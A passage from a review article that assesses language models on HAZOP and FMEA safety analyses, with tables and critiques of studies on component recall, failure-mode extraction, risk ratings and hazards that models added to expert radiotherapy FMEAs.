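| Find one fact (8) | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.98 |
| Find several facts (2) | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| Trace a path (5) | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Predict an effect (3) | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Describe the process (1) | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| All questions (19) | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.78 |

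Much of GPT-5's difficulty in tracing paths came from having to read the image. Its score rose from 0.67 to 0.92 when it no longer had to work out the connections from drawn lines.

In Lee and colleagues' study, however, the graph let GPT-4o-mini find single facts almost perfectly but barely improved its ability to trace paths and didn't improve its ability to predict effects. The model seems to have trouble with the reasoning those two tasks require. With a graph, it would probably misread fewer valves in a HAZOP but still get many causes and consequences wrong.

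Each score averages ratings for relatedness, completeness, correctness and coherence, so a wrong answer on the right topic still earns points. Haiku's wrong relief-valve pressure, for example, got 0.2 for correctness but 0.6 for relatedness. GPT-5 may therefore have traced more paths wrongly than its score of 0.67 for tracing paths on the image suggests. Only five questions tested this skill, all using one published example drawing, and none of the models had to write a HAZOP.

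More detailed data did not always help. GPT-5 scored 0.82 for tracing paths with the complete graph and 0.92 with the simplified version in the table, which leaves out drawing data and merges minor parts into larger ones. Using the original engineering file cost 17.5 cents per question, compared with 2.7 cents for the simplified graph. *Talking like Piping and Instrumentation Diagrams (P&IDs)* (Alimin, Schulze Balhorn and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study from the same group, reported that one simple page in the original file format took more than 150,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process.

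Most plants have their drawings only on paper or as PDFs, so someone has to convert them into a graph first, which can introduce errors. But an engineer can inspect the graph and correct errors such as a missing check valve before the HAZOP starts. When a model works directly from an image, nobody can see how it read the symbols until something looks wrong in the worksheet.

A graph also lets an ordinary program check some of what the model writes. *Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control* (Schall, 2026) describes such a checker for proposed control actions, not for HAZOP. It looks up whether the equipment in a proposal exists, whether it can be operated, whether its fail state matches the drawing, and what lies downstream. In a test with 43 specially written proposals, it caught all the invalid ones of the types it covered. All the plants were simulated,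 and the result doesn't extend to other types of error.

A HAZOP version could reject any safeguard whose tag isn't on the drawing. It could also trace the high-level alarm in the made-up plant back to its sensor, find that the control valve uses that sensor too, and warn the team not to credit the alarm as a safeguard when the sensor fails. It couldn't check whether the relief valve is large enough, because that depends on flow rates and fluid properties as well as connections.

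Simulation can test some of that physics. Equinor's *Automated HAZOP from STID and Simulation* describes a tool that a model or an engineer can run on a structured description of a process. It simulates normal operation, repeats the simulation with equipment failures, and returns HAZOP rows with the simulated results as evidence. A simulation of the feed valve sticking shut would show that the level in the vessel doesn't rise, and so that the sentence text similarity scored highly is false. Equinor still requires human review. The tool's scenarios are equipment failures, so the team has to supply cases such as an operator opening the wrong valve during start-up.

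## How much of an expert FMEA can models reproduce?

An FMEA deals mainly with equipment failures, and the analyst can go through the parts one at a time, which looks easier for a model than tracing a deviation through a whole plant. In the largest comparison with expert FMEAs, the best single model listed about 60% of the parts the experts had listed, but the comparison covered only parts. The evidence on failure modes, causes and effects is thinner. Product safety experts reviewed one model's severity, occurrence and detection ratings, and more than half of their verdicts were "fair" or "poor".

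### Listing the parts

Lynch and colleagues at IBM had a database of 714 expert-written FMEAs of industrial equipment. They used 571 as a source of examples, 71 to choose prompts and settings, and 72 to test the models. Companies usually keep such documents private, so the models had probably not seen the answers in training, which is an advantage over tests that use the *STPA Handbook*.

The prompt named the equipment in a few words, such as "Electrical Submersible Pump", and the model had to list the components that might fail. A program then compared each list with the expert's:

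1. It computed an embedding for every component name.
2. For each of the expert's components, it collected the model's components that were similar enough to count as candidates, and put the closest first.
3. It went through the expert's components, starting with those that had the closest candidates, and gave each one the best candidate still available.
4. It divided the number of candidates it had used by the number of components on the expert's list, which gives recall.

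Lynch and colleagues don't give the similarity threshold they used for scoring, so it is hard to know how generous the matching was.

They tested three open models with no examples, and then with the 5 or 15 expert FMEAs whose equipment names were closest to the one in the prompt. The table gives recall and then precision by matching, with the most relevant example placed first:

| Model | No examples | 5 examples | 15 examples |
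|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (70B) | 0.176 / 0.165 | 0.499 / 0.526 | 0.605 / 0.569 |
| Flan-UL2 (20B) | 0.047 / 0.218 | 0.411 / 0.614 | 0.470 / 0.604 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.135 / 0.114 | 0.438 / 0.544 | 0.452 / 0.472 |

Examples more than tripled Llama 3's recall. Part of that gain could come from learning the format, since a model without examples has no way of knowing whether the experts would write "motor" or list the windings, bearings and seals separately. An earlier paper by the same team, Lynch, Lorenzi and colleagues (2024), in *FMEA Builder*, helps to separate the two effects, because it also tried a single example chosen at random. A random example shows the format but says little about the equipment in question. Recall for failure locations was:

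| Model | No example | Random example | Retrieved examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B) | 0.229 | 0.243 | 0.559 |
| Flan-UL2 | 0.031 | 0.176 | 0.454 |
| Mixtral 8x7B (compressed) | 0.040 | 0.121 | 0.482 |

Format explains about a third of Flan-UL2's gain and almost none of Llama 2's. Most of the improvement came from access to what experts had written about similar equipment.

This makes it harder to tell how much the models contributed. An expert's component list for one centrifugal pump will contain most of the components of another, so a program that copied the list from the closest FMEA might also score well. Neither paper reports that baseline. If copying had reached a recall of 0.5, Llama 3 would have added only about 0.1. The source of the components doesn't matter to an engineer who wants a first draft, but the recall of 0.605 doesn't measure Llama 3's own knowledge of pumps.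 The 0.176 figure is a closer measure, though it is probably too low because of the differences in format.

### Merging several lists

Lynch and colleagues also combined the outputs of several models and prompts. Their program removes near-duplicates within each list, pools the lists, groups items whose similarity is at least 0.95, and counts the items in each group. It keeps a group only if the count reaches a set minimum. A minimum of 1 keeps every group, while a minimum of 5 keeps only the components that all five outputs named.

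The effect is easier to see in numbers of components. For an asset with 20 components on the expert's list, the average scores would work out roughly as follows:

| Rule | Recall | Precision | Components kept | Match the expert's | Match nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single output (Llama 3) | 0.605 | 0.569 | 21 | 12 | 9 |
| Keep everything from five outputs | 0.669 | 0.457 | 29 | 13 | 16 |
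| Keep what at least two of the five named | 0.610 | 0.584 | 21 | 12 | 9 |
| Keep what all five named | 0.309 | 0.910 | 7 | 6 | 1 |

Keeping every component that appears in any output raises recall but lowers precision, because it also keeps every output's mistakes. Requiring agreement between outputs raises precision, because different outputs seldom make the same mistake, but it lowers recall by discarding real components that only one or two of them list. The paper's abstract reports the recall of 0.669 and the precision of 0.91 side by side, but they come from opposite settings. The list with the precision of 0.91 omits more than two thirds of the expert's components.

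In a safety analysis, the discarded items are the main concern. Suppose five outputs for the water heater all list the tank, the thermometer and the heating element, and one of them also lists the relay that switches the element. Requiring agreement would remove the relay, and with it the overnight overheating that a stuck relay causes. Agreement also depends on wording. At a threshold of 0.95, "seal" and "mechanical seal" could easily be grouped separately, so a component that appears in every output might still be discarded.

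At the balanced setting, which keeps the components that two of the five outputs named, merging scored almost the same as Llama 3 alone. One likely reason is that the five outputs were far from independent, since they came from only two models, Llama 3 and Flan-UL2, and otherwise differed mainly in the order of the examples in the prompt. Even a merged list that kept every component from all five outputs missed a third of the expert's components.

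Keeping everything is still probably the best setting when an expert will review the list. Compared with the two-vote rule, it adds about one matched component and seven unmatched ones per asset. An engineer can strike out seven part names in a minute or two, and some of the seven may be real parts that the original experts left out.

### The columns after the parts

An FMEA row begins with a component. In IBM's format, the row then gives a failure mode, which consists of a degradation mechanism, such as wear, and an influence that causes it, such as poor lubrication. Preventive tasks and a maintenance schedule follow. In *FMEA Builder*, Lynch and colleagues list six such sections and conclude that models with retrieved examples can correctly generate over half of the content an FMEA needs. They scored only two of the six sections: the failure locations and the "equipment boundary", a short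 description of the equipment and its main components. Neither IBM paper measures how well a model reproduces failure modes, effects or ratings.

Text similarity also overstates Flan-UL2's performance on boundaries. Its boundary descriptions scored 0.787 for word overlap with the experts' but contained only 57% of the components.

*FMEA Builder* also made failure locations easier for the models to identify by giving them the expert's boundary, which already names the main components. In real use, the model would work from a boundary it had written itself, with many components missing.

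Such gaps compound across the FMEA. A model that finds 60% of the components and 60% of the failure modes for each one reproduces 36% of the expert's rows, assuming that components have similar numbers of failure modes. The second 60% is a guess, because nobody scored the failure-mode column.

*An Intelligent Fault Diagnosis Method for General Aviation Aircraft* (2026) gives a rough idea of how well models identify causes and effects. In the study, a language model wrote reports explaining aircraft engine faults that another program had diagnosed from sensor data. The reports covered 34% of the relevant causal chains in the engine's FMEA when the model had no access to it, and 71% when the FMEA was in the prompt. The model was asked to explain faults rather than reproduce an FMEA, so the 34% may understate what it could have listed if asked. Still, the result suggests that general knowledge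 of engines leaves out many of the specialised chains.

Lynch and colleagues had one reliability engineer use their tool to produce 100 complete FMEAs. Generating, reviewing and correcting each one took about four hours, compared with the several person-days that an earlier publication gives for the traditional process. The saving is plausible, but the comparison has weaknesses. One person reviewing a draft does a different job from a group of specialists in a meeting, and Lynch and colleagues did not compare the 100 FMEAs with ones made the usual way. They also don't report how much the engineer had to correct, which would have been useful evidence about the columns they didn't score.

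### Failures that someone had already described

Two studies by another team scored failure modes and reported high figures, but their models were given descriptions of failures that had already happened.

*Integrating large language models for improved failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)* (El Hassani, Masrour and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to extract the failure mode from each of 100 negative reviews by car owners and to suggest the other FMEA entries. There were 20 reviews each about doors, tyres, seats, wheels and windows. The researchers drew them from about 227,000 online reviews, after removing those that mentioned no car part and using a fine-tuned GPT-3 to pick out the negative ones.

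Two researchers first worked through the reviews independently and settled their differences by discussion. They then scored each of the model's answers 0, 1 or 2 points. After they excluded a few unclear cases, 78% of the failure modes got 2 points, 11% got 1 and 11% got 0. The paper's 84% accuracy is the average score, with half credit for 1-point answers.

The partial answers were mostly too general. One owner wrote that the two rear windows could not be opened, and GPT-3.5 Turbo recorded "window failure". An engineer could not act on that, because a window that won't open has different causes and consequences from one that won't close. In four of the answers that got no points, the model found no failure mode, and in three it reported one that wasn't in the review.

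The effects scored 85.5% on the same kind of scale, and here GPT-3.5 Turbo went slightly beyond the text. For a review about water leaking in at the doors, it added possible damage to the interior, which the owner hadn't mentioned. This is a sensible inference from a known failure, but predicting the leak from a drawing of the door is a different task.

The follow-up, *AI driven FMEA* (2025), ran three newer models on 100 reviews and compared their failure modes with those that two experts had extracted. This time GPT-4o did the scoring, on a scale from 1 to 10:

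| Model | Average similarity | Reviews scoring 6 or more | Reviews scoring 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.35 | 91 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 8.07 | 87 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.13 | 80 | 11 |

GPT-4o scored all the models, including itself, but did not give itself the highest score. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4o could easily be due to chance, since it is about 0.9 standard errors if the two sets of scores are treated as independent samples. Gemini's deficit is probably real, but part of it may reflect wording, because Gemini tended to phrase its failure modes differently from the experts.

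The paper counts a similarity score of 6 out of 10 as "substantial agreement", partly based on a well-known guide to interpreting kappa, which is a different measure. "Window failure" might well get a 6. The results also don't show how far the newer models improved on GPT-3.5 Turbo, because people had scored that model on a different scale.

Some of the lowest scores resulted from the experts' mistakes. One owner complained that the car did not handle well in rain or snow. The model found a failure mode in this complaint but the experts did not, so the model's answer got a score of 1. The team later agreed that the model was right.

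Extracting failures from complaints is useful because no engineer will read 18,000 of them, and a manufacturer with a product already on the market would want those failures in its next FMEA. But a team designing a new product has no complaints to draw on, and it does an FMEA to foresee failures before anything is built.

Renu (2025), in *Extracting FMEA information from publicly available datasets using large language models*, used US government vehicle recall records to compare more directly what a model produces with and without source data. For child car seats, Renu reduced 1,097 records to 262 distinct pairs of defect and consequence, uploaded them to Microsoft Copilot, and asked for a table of the ten most common defects with their consequences, severity, failure modes and root causes. Renu then told Copilot to ignore the file and produce the same kind of table from general knowledge,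 and repeated the exercise for brake lights.

When Copilot was given the records, it listed "buckle engagement failure" and "excessive buckle release force" as separate defects. The closest entry in the table it made without them was "defective chest clips". With the records, it also used industry terms, such as "tether webbing" instead of "strap", and referred to non-compliance with standards. The brake light table it made without records tended not to separate defects clearly from failure modes.

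These comparisons are qualitative, and more specific entries aren't necessarily more accurate. In the condition without records, Copilot was told to ignore a file that was still in the conversation. If the file influenced its output anyway, the true difference is larger than the one Renu saw.

Renu, who has industry experience with FMEA, also analysed the records by hand. Copilot's tables covered more components than Renu's but listed only one failure mode for each, while Renu listed several. Copilot also miscounted defects because it did not always merge descriptions that differed only slightly. Those counts determined the top ten defects, so a common failure described in many ways could be left off the list.

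### Failure modes from a product's name alone

For *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?* (2025), Collier, Gruss and Abrahams asked ChatGPT 3.5 in November 2023, without giving it any records, about six kinds of consumer product with a history of recalls: fire extinguishers, dehumidifiers, hammers, window blinds, dry-erase boards and bath toys. For each one, they asked it to list failure modes, turn them into an FMEA table, suggest ways to reduce the risks, and write guidance for designers, users and regulators.

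Thirteen product safety professionals rated the results from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). They produced 24 assessments, none of them for bath toys:

| Part of the output | Average rating | Rated good or better |
|---|---|---|
| Failure modes: completeness | 3.38 | 79% |
| Failure modes: correctness | 3.25 | 71% |
| Severity ratings | 2.58 | 46% |
| Likelihood (occurrence) ratings | 2.35 | 30% |
| Detection ratings | 2.30 | 35% |
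| Risk reductions: completeness | 3.13 | 71% |
| Risk reductions: correctness | 3.25 | 71% |
| Guidance for users | 3.13 | 67% |
| Guidance for designers | 2.71 | 54% |
| Guidance for regulators | 2.46 | 42% |

The experts were often surprised by how many failure modes ChatGPT listed. Some were less obvious, such as hazards from dry-erase markers and the failure of safety devices themselves. One expert thought the output would be a good starting point for someone with no training attempting a first failure analysis.

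The omissions could be serious. An expert who reviewed the fire extinguisher analysis noted that ChatGPT had named the key components but left out the pressure vessel, which is critical enough to need regular third-party inspection. Experts can rate completeness as "good" despite a gap like that, because the rating is an overall impression and they did not first write their own lists.

ChatGPT also listed causes and effects as failure modes. For a hammer, it listed a slippery grip, which is one possible cause of the actual failure mode, losing hold of the hammer. For window blinds, it listed strangulation, which is an effect. This matters because someone who treats the slippery grip as the failure mode will fix the grip and may never ask what else could make a user lose hold, such as a handle too thick for a small hand.

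Some of ChatGPT's suggestions were absurd, such as building eye protection into a hammer and keeping fire extinguishers wherever people use dry-erase markers. It often assumed that home products would be used in a workplace with supervisors and protective equipment.

ChatGPT's remedies in Collier and colleagues' study depended less on human behaviour than those in the HAZOP worksheets from Lee and colleagues' study. Collier and colleagues sorted 114 of ChatGPT's suggestions and found that 63 removed the hazard through design, 17 added a guard or protective equipment, and 34 relied on warnings or training. The difference may come from the task, since a question about designing a hammer is more likely to lead to design changes than a drawing of a finished plant is.

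Collier and colleagues then gave the same prompts to GPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Perplexity, and combined the failure modes from these tools and ChatGPT 3.5 into one table. Of the 46 entries they considered valid, GPT-4 had listed 32, ChatGPT 3.5 had 31, Copilot had 28 and Perplexity had 18. GPT-4 and ChatGPT 3.5 had nearly equal totals but found different failure modes. GPT-4 had eight of the nine entries for dry-erase boards but only four of the seven for dehumidifiers, while ChatGPT 3.5 had all seven dehumidifier entries. Merging helps more here than it did with IBM's component lists, perhaps because the models worked without shared examples. Nearly all the entries in the table came from the tools themselves, so failure modes that all four overlooked are mostly absent, and these shares don't measure recall against an expert's FMEA.

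The ratings come from only thirteen expert volunteers, and just two assessments covered window blinds. The experts knew that an AI had written the text, which may have made some harsher and others more lenient. They also didn't rate a human-made FMEA on the same scale, so nobody knows whether a junior engineer's failure modes would have averaged 3.4 or 4.5. The ranking within the table is more trustworthy than the numbers because the same people rated every row. The ratings for severity, likelihood and detection are all near the bottom.

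### What would an accurate rating be?

ChatGPT 3.5's ratings had little connection to the hazards. It gave different severities to different entries for strangulation, although the injury is the same. When Collier and colleagues asked for a key to the ratings, it switched from a scale of 1 to 10 to a scale of 1 to 5. In another attempt, they told it to focus on safety hazards and reason step by step. It produced some rows with "None" as both the hazard and the injury, but rated their severity from 3 to 6, their likelihood 5 or 6 and their detection 7 or 8. Multiplying such ratings gives a row with no hazard a risk priority number between 105 and 288. Much of that range is above Nair and colleagues' threshold of 125.

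Later models also rate differently from experts. In the study by Nair and colleagues, models gave an average severity of 7.3 to failure modes that experts rated 4.1. The review *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) lists inconsistent ratings among the weaknesses of language models, but credits machine learning in general with making ratings more consistent. Consistency alone has little value, because a program that gave every failure mode the same ratings would be perfectly consistent.

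The most favourable result comes from the car industry. *AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry* (Diwakaruni and Krishnamurthy, 2026) tested general-purpose models on producing FMEAs from architecture diagrams of several automotive systems. Against an expert-validated reference, the models were 92% accurate at extracting signals and classifying components, and 70–90% accurate at rating severity, occurrence and detection.

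The 92% is fairly easy to interpret, because a signal is either on the diagram or it isn't. It also fits the pattern in which models do best when the answer is in front of them, although poorly drawn diagrams lowered the quality considerably. The 70–90% is harder to interpret. "Accurate" could mean that the model chose exactly the expert's number, came within a point of it, or put the failure mode in the same priority class. The water heater's low-reading thermometer shows how much this matters:

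| | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number | Exactly right | Within one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 8 | 3 | 5 | 120 | – | – |
| Model A | 7 | 4 | 6 | 168 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Model B | 8 | 3 | 9 | 216 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

Model A is 0% or 100% accurate, depending on the definition of accuracy. Both models raise the thermometer's risk priority number from just below the threshold of 125 to well above it. If each of the three ratings is exactly right 70% of the time, and the errors are independent, all three are right for only 34% of failure modes. If each is right 90% of the time, all three are right for 73%.

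A lenient definition would also reward guessing. If 80% of an expert's detection ratings lie between 4 and 6, a program that always answers 5 is within one point of the expert's rating 80% of the time without reading the diagram. Reports of rating accuracy should therefore include the accuracy of a constant guess.

A model's agreement with one expert also needs to be compared with a second expert's. Matching an expert 80% of the time might be very good at the British radiotherapy centre, where staff disagreed widely, but mediocre in a team that shares a detailed rating table. Renu likewise says that the rating scales lead to disagreement unless the team defines them in thorough, quantified terms.

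The three ratings are subjective to different degrees. Severity is a judgement about the final effect, and a good rating table can determine much of it. Detection depends on the product's existing tests and alarms, and a model has this information only if someone supplies it. Diwakaruni and Krishnamurthy also found that their models could not reliably create new detection measures, so an engineer would still have to work out how to lower a high detection rating.

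Occurrence is the least subjective rating, because a part fails at some actual rate. An architecture diagram shows that a car has a wheel-speed sensor but not how often such sensors drift. The owners' reviews did not show how often parts fail either. El Hassani and colleagues had no data to justify any particular number, so they did not score GPT-3.5 Turbo's ratings. A manufacturer with warranty claims could check both a model's and its own experts' occurrence ratings against real failure rates.

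## Which hazards did models find that experts had missed?

Matching a model's output against an expert list counts its discoveries as errors, so finding them takes a different kind of study. In the best one, from MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, Nair and colleagues used four models to look for failure modes in radiotherapy software that experts had already analysed twice. The team accepted 79 suggestions as new and rated three of them high-risk, but people had already described or demonstrated much of what those three cover.

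### What a claim of discovery needs

Four things have to be in place before anyone can say that a model found a hazard the experts had missed:

- a serious earlier analysis, in which experts had a fair chance of finding the hazard;
- the removal of everything that analysis already contains, including items in different words;
- a judgement, by people who know the system, that the remaining items are real;
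- a measure of how much each one matters.

Many claims lack at least one of these. Qi and colleagues reported supersets of very short expert lists, and Raeisdanaei and colleagues did not compare GPT-4o's accepted scenarios with an earlier list.

Removing known items can greatly shrink a list of generated failure modes. In *i-SART*, a 2024 paper on a shared database of radiotherapy failure modes, Silvis-Cividjian, Zhou and colleagues trained an older kind of text generator on 584 failure modes and 1,721 incident headlines. It produced 640 artificial failure modes. A radiotherapy expert found 230 of them useful, but only 9 were new to the database, so counting all the useful ones as new would overstate the discoveries by a factor of about 25.

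### Seventy-nine additions to two expert FMEAs

The software in Nair and colleagues' study is the Radiation Planning Assistant, a web-based program developed at MD Anderson. A clinic uploads a CT scan and an order containing the prescription, and staff approve both. The program then draws contours (outlines of the tumour and nearby organs) and calculates a treatment plan. The clinic is expected to check the plan in its own software before treating the patient.

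Both earlier FMEAs were thorough. Kisling, Johnson and colleagues (2019), in *A risk assessment of automated treatment planning and recommendations for clinical deployment*, examined one technique for treating cervical cancer and listed 68 failure modes with 113 causes. Test results from about 500 patient scans supported some of the occurrence ratings, and six physicists at four centres in South Africa and Botswana reviewed the list. Nealon, Balter and colleagues (2021), in *Curbing the Errors From Automated Tools Based On An FMEA*, listed 290 failure modes and scored them in twenty 90-minute meetings. They changed the software and the training to address the 21 that scored above 125.

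Nair's team included three medical physicists, three software developers and some quality assurance engineers, all with at least three years' experience with the program. Each member chose one of four models: ChatGPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, phi4-reasoning or OpenAI's open model oss-120B. They didn't use a standard prompt. One member supplied the user manual, and others steered their model towards particular risks, such as neural-network errors. All of them questioned their model over several rounds.

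The team then pooled the suggestions, merged duplicates and discarded unsuitable items by consensus. It rated the rest without looking at the models' ratings.

| | Number | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate failure modes | 190 | 100% |
| Not meaningful or not relevant | 44 | 23% |
| Duplicates | 67 | 35% |
| Judged new | 79 | 42% |
| Judged new and rated above 125 | 3 | 1.6% |

The 42% may be too high. The team also removed failure modes that were already in the earlier FMEAs, but the other groups account for all 190 candidates. The team may have removed these failure modes before counting the candidates, in which case the models' real yield was lower, or it may have counted them as duplicates.

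These are the ten new failure modes with the highest risk priority numbers:

| Rank | Failure mode | S | O | D | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | QA step bypassed | 8 | 5 | 9 | 360 |
| 2 | Responsibility silently deferred to others | 8 | 4 | 8 | 256 |
| 3 | No one designated to validate contours | 6 | 4 | 8 | 192 |
| 4 | AI output biased for specific ethnic groups | 5 | 7 | 3 | 105 |
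| 5 | User permissions misconfigured | 9 | 5 | 2 | 90 |
| 6 | Non-oncologists accept prescription | 9 | 5 | 2 | 90 |
| 7 | Software limitation with complex anatomy | 8 | 5 | 2 | 80 |
| 8 | Procedures or training not fully understood | 9 | 8 | 1 | 72 |
| 9 | User imports an older draft of the plan | 6 | 2 | 6 | 72 |
| 10 | Structure misinterpreted because of its name | 5 | 2 | 7 | 70 |

The first three are far enough above the threshold of 125 that changing any rating by one point would not bring them below it. But one more point for detection would also put ranks 4, 5, 6 and 8 above it.

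Most of the 79 are minor, with an average risk priority number of 36. About 4% exceeded the threshold, compared with 7% of the 290 in the larger expert FMEA. A lower share is expected because the earlier teams had probably found the worst failures first. Still, "QA step bypassed" scored above 288, the highest score left in that FMEA after the corrections. If both teams used the scale the same way, the models had proposed a failure that belonged at the top of the list.

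### The models could not tell which additions mattered

The models' own ratings would have been a poor guide to the important items:

| Average for the 79 failure modes | Models | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 7.3 | 4.1 |
| Occurrence | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Detection | 5.4 | 2.8 |
| Risk priority number | 110 | 36 |

The models rated failures as more severe and harder to detect than the experts did. Part of the gap arose because, when models suggested the same failure mode, the team kept the version with the higher risk priority number.

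An overall tendency to rate too high would be easy to correct if the models ranked the failure modes in the right order. Nair and colleagues measured this with the concordance index, the share of pairs of failure modes for which the models and the experts agree on which is riskier. A value of 1 means complete agreement, and 0.5 is what chance would produce. The result was 0.53, which Nair and colleagues call modest agreement, but it is hardly better than chance. The experts had to go through all 79 failure modes. If the models' order were random, someone who read only the top ten in their ranking would find, on average, 0.4 of the three high-risk ones.

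Two groups of users in South Africa then reviewed the top ten. They accepted the first three as possible but described local safeguards, including plan checks by physicists and a final review by a radiation oncologist. They also agreed that staff could become complacent if they believed the program had already checked everything. They thought the permission failures were unlikely, and that problems with unusual anatomy and biased contours were real but usually visible on review.

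The groups had not encountered most of the ten failures in practice. Their comments are better evidence that the failures are plausible than that they are important. The groups also may not have been independent judges, because medical physicists from two South African universities co-wrote the paper.

### How new are the top items?

Nair and colleagues acknowledge that "QA step bypassed" resembles "necessary physics QA not performed", an item in the 290-item FMEA, but they argue that the causes differ. The earlier item came from automation bias, in which users trust the automated plan too much and skip their own review. In the new item, users assume that the software will catch all errors, or that the system or a colleague has already done the checks.

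The distinction is slight. Nealon and colleagues define automation bias as a tendency to rely too heavily on the results of automated systems, and a user who assumes the software will catch every error is relying on it too heavily. Relying on a colleague is a different cause, but the second-ranked item, "responsibility silently deferred to others", already covers it.

The cause affects the remedy. A clinic can reduce overtrust by teaching users what the program gets wrong, but it deals with unclear roles by naming who must do each check. The models may therefore have added a useful cause to a failure mode that experts had already identified. Kisling and colleagues counted causes separately, so they would presumably have recorded it as a 114th cause rather than a 69th failure mode.

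The team's 2019 list contains other items that closely resemble the new ones. "No comprehensive review", for the physician's check of the plan, had a risk priority number of 300. "Approved by person without correct rights", which the team attributed to shared logins or incorrect rights, scored 180. Ranks 5 and 6 in the new list look like that item split in two, each with half the score. If the team had applied its own rule more strictly, it would have removed them.

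Ranks 2 and 3 have a different kind of precedent. *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools* (Nealon, Douglas and colleagues, 2023) describes tests in which researchers planted errors in the program's inputs and watched whether clinical staff noticed. They asked physicists to approve contours without warning them of possible errors. In the final round, slices were missing from a contour, and none of the physicists noticed. Several said contouring wasn't one of their clinical responsibilities. The researchers concluded that radiation oncologists had to review the contours thoroughly before approving the plan.

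That is almost the same as "no one designated to validate contours", and it was seen in an experiment on the same program three years before Nair and colleagues published. Two of the researchers, Douglas and Court, worked on both studies. The experiment is good evidence that the hazard is real, but it also shows that people had found it without a language model. The developers knew about the hazard, though it may have been missing from the FMEA tables.

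The same experiment suggests that Nair's team may have discarded a real hazard. The team gave "hesitation to raise concerns or ask questions" as an example of an item it excluded as not meaningful, but some of the physicists in 2023 had said they did not feel comfortable questioning the program's output or the physicians' judgement. The suggestion was vague, but so was "responsibility silently deferred to others", which the team kept and ranked second.

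### Would another human session have found as much?

Nair and colleagues did not ask a human team to spend another session on the program without a model, so some of the 79 might be what people find when they look again. If the FMEA by one of the two English hospital teams had been the earlier analysis, about two thirds of the other team's list would have counted as new, with no model involved. Nobody had vetted those items as Nair's team vetted its candidates, so that share isn't directly comparable with the 42%, but it shows that a second look can easily produce additions.

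People also add to lists that already draw on many analyses. *An AI-assisted, failure mode-based toolkit for proactive risk management in radiotherapy* (Sarchosoglou, Genitsarios and colleagues, 2026) describes i-SART, a database that held 419 distinct failure modes from ten earlier studies. During the evaluation, users submitted 14 failure modes, several of which were new to the database. One was scheduling external radiotherapy and brachytherapy (radiation from a source placed inside the body) on the same day.

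It is also unclear how much the developers and the models each contributed to the findings in Nair's study. A developer who asks a model about data-handling errors has already decided where to look. The model may then name a failure the developer would not have thought of, or just put the developer's suspicion into words. The prompts varied so much between team members that the study can't distinguish these two cases or show which model or way of prompting worked best.

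Nair and colleagues also don't report how many of the earlier experts' failure modes the models reproduced. In the 2019 FMEA, the highest-scoring failure, at 504, was that the program could misidentify the isocentre, the point at which the treatment beams are aimed. If the models found unclear responsibilities but missed this failure, they would be useful only after an expert FMEA. A clinic without the time for twenty meetings might reasonably start with a model's list if the models found both.

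### Counts from other studies

Few other studies report how many additions experts accepted. In an early experiment by Silvis-Cividjian and colleagues, a radiotherapy expert found four of 11 failure modes from GPT-3 useful. The same expert found six of 11 useful from a Markov chain, a much simpler program that chooses each word from the statistics of the words before it. The difference means little with so few items and one judge, but a program that doesn't reason about radiotherapy can evidently prompt an expert to recognise a hazard.

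One of the Markov chain's sentences said that the patient's head was not in the ideal position. The expert had seen this many times but said it would never have come to mind spontaneously. Additions like this fill gaps in the worksheet with hazards the profession already knows about.

The review *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* reports that Xu (2025) used ChatGPT to find failure modes of electric scooters and car seats that human analysts had missed, but it gives no counts. The HAZOP studies by Lee and colleagues and by Fulford and colleagues measured validity and coverage, not the number of hazards an earlier team had missed. For STPA, the closest thing to a count is Qi and colleagues' comparison with short published lists.

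### Generic risks, organisation and design facts

GPT-3's useful suggestions included "Patient or nurse falls", which could happen in any hospital. The experts who reviewed ChatGPT's guidance for Collier and colleagues also found it too generic. Generic items are easy to produce because they require no knowledge of the design, but they can still be worth including if everyone on the team assumed someone else had dealt with them.

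The most important additions in Nair's study were organisational. Of the 79 failure modes, 40 were software errors and 19 were operator errors. Operator errors made up six of the top ten, including the first three, while only one of the ten was a software error.

Experts may have left these hazards out because they carry out an FMEA by going through a process step by step, and assigning responsibility is not one of the steps. Kisling and colleagues also assumed a clinic that followed American accreditation requirements, including a physicist's review of each plan. This assumption is reasonable for rating the software, but it makes a missing review easy to overlook. A model prompted without it can list the missing review as a hazard.

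The experts had covered this area. According to *Clinical adoption of deep learning target auto-segmentation for radiation therapy*, the largest group of failure modes in the 290-item FMEA concerned editing, reviewing and uploading contours. Human teams can also reach the general conclusion without a model. In *Multicentre prospective risk analysis* (2025), experts who carried out an FMEA of a fully automated radiotherapy workflow rated the points where people interact with the automation among the higher risks and considered the technical parts low-risk.

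The warning "no one designated to validate contours" would apply to almost any automated tool if "contours" were replaced with "output". "User imports an older draft of the plan" is more specific, because writing it requires knowing that the clinic downloads the plan and loads it into a separate system, where an earlier version may still be available. The user manual describes this sort of detail, but nobody reported which prompt produced the item.

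The experts gave the older-draft failure a risk priority number of only 72. But when the South African users discussed the failures at the bottom of the top ten, they raised only exporting the wrong plan as a practical concern. This is weak evidence, from one comment about one item, that additions based on the design can be more useful to a clinic than their scores suggest.

### Has anything confirmed an addition?

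None of these studies reports that a later test, design change or incident confirmed a hazard that a model had added. Nair and colleagues recommend more training on who is accountable for checks, and leave introducing safeguards and rating the failures again to future studies.

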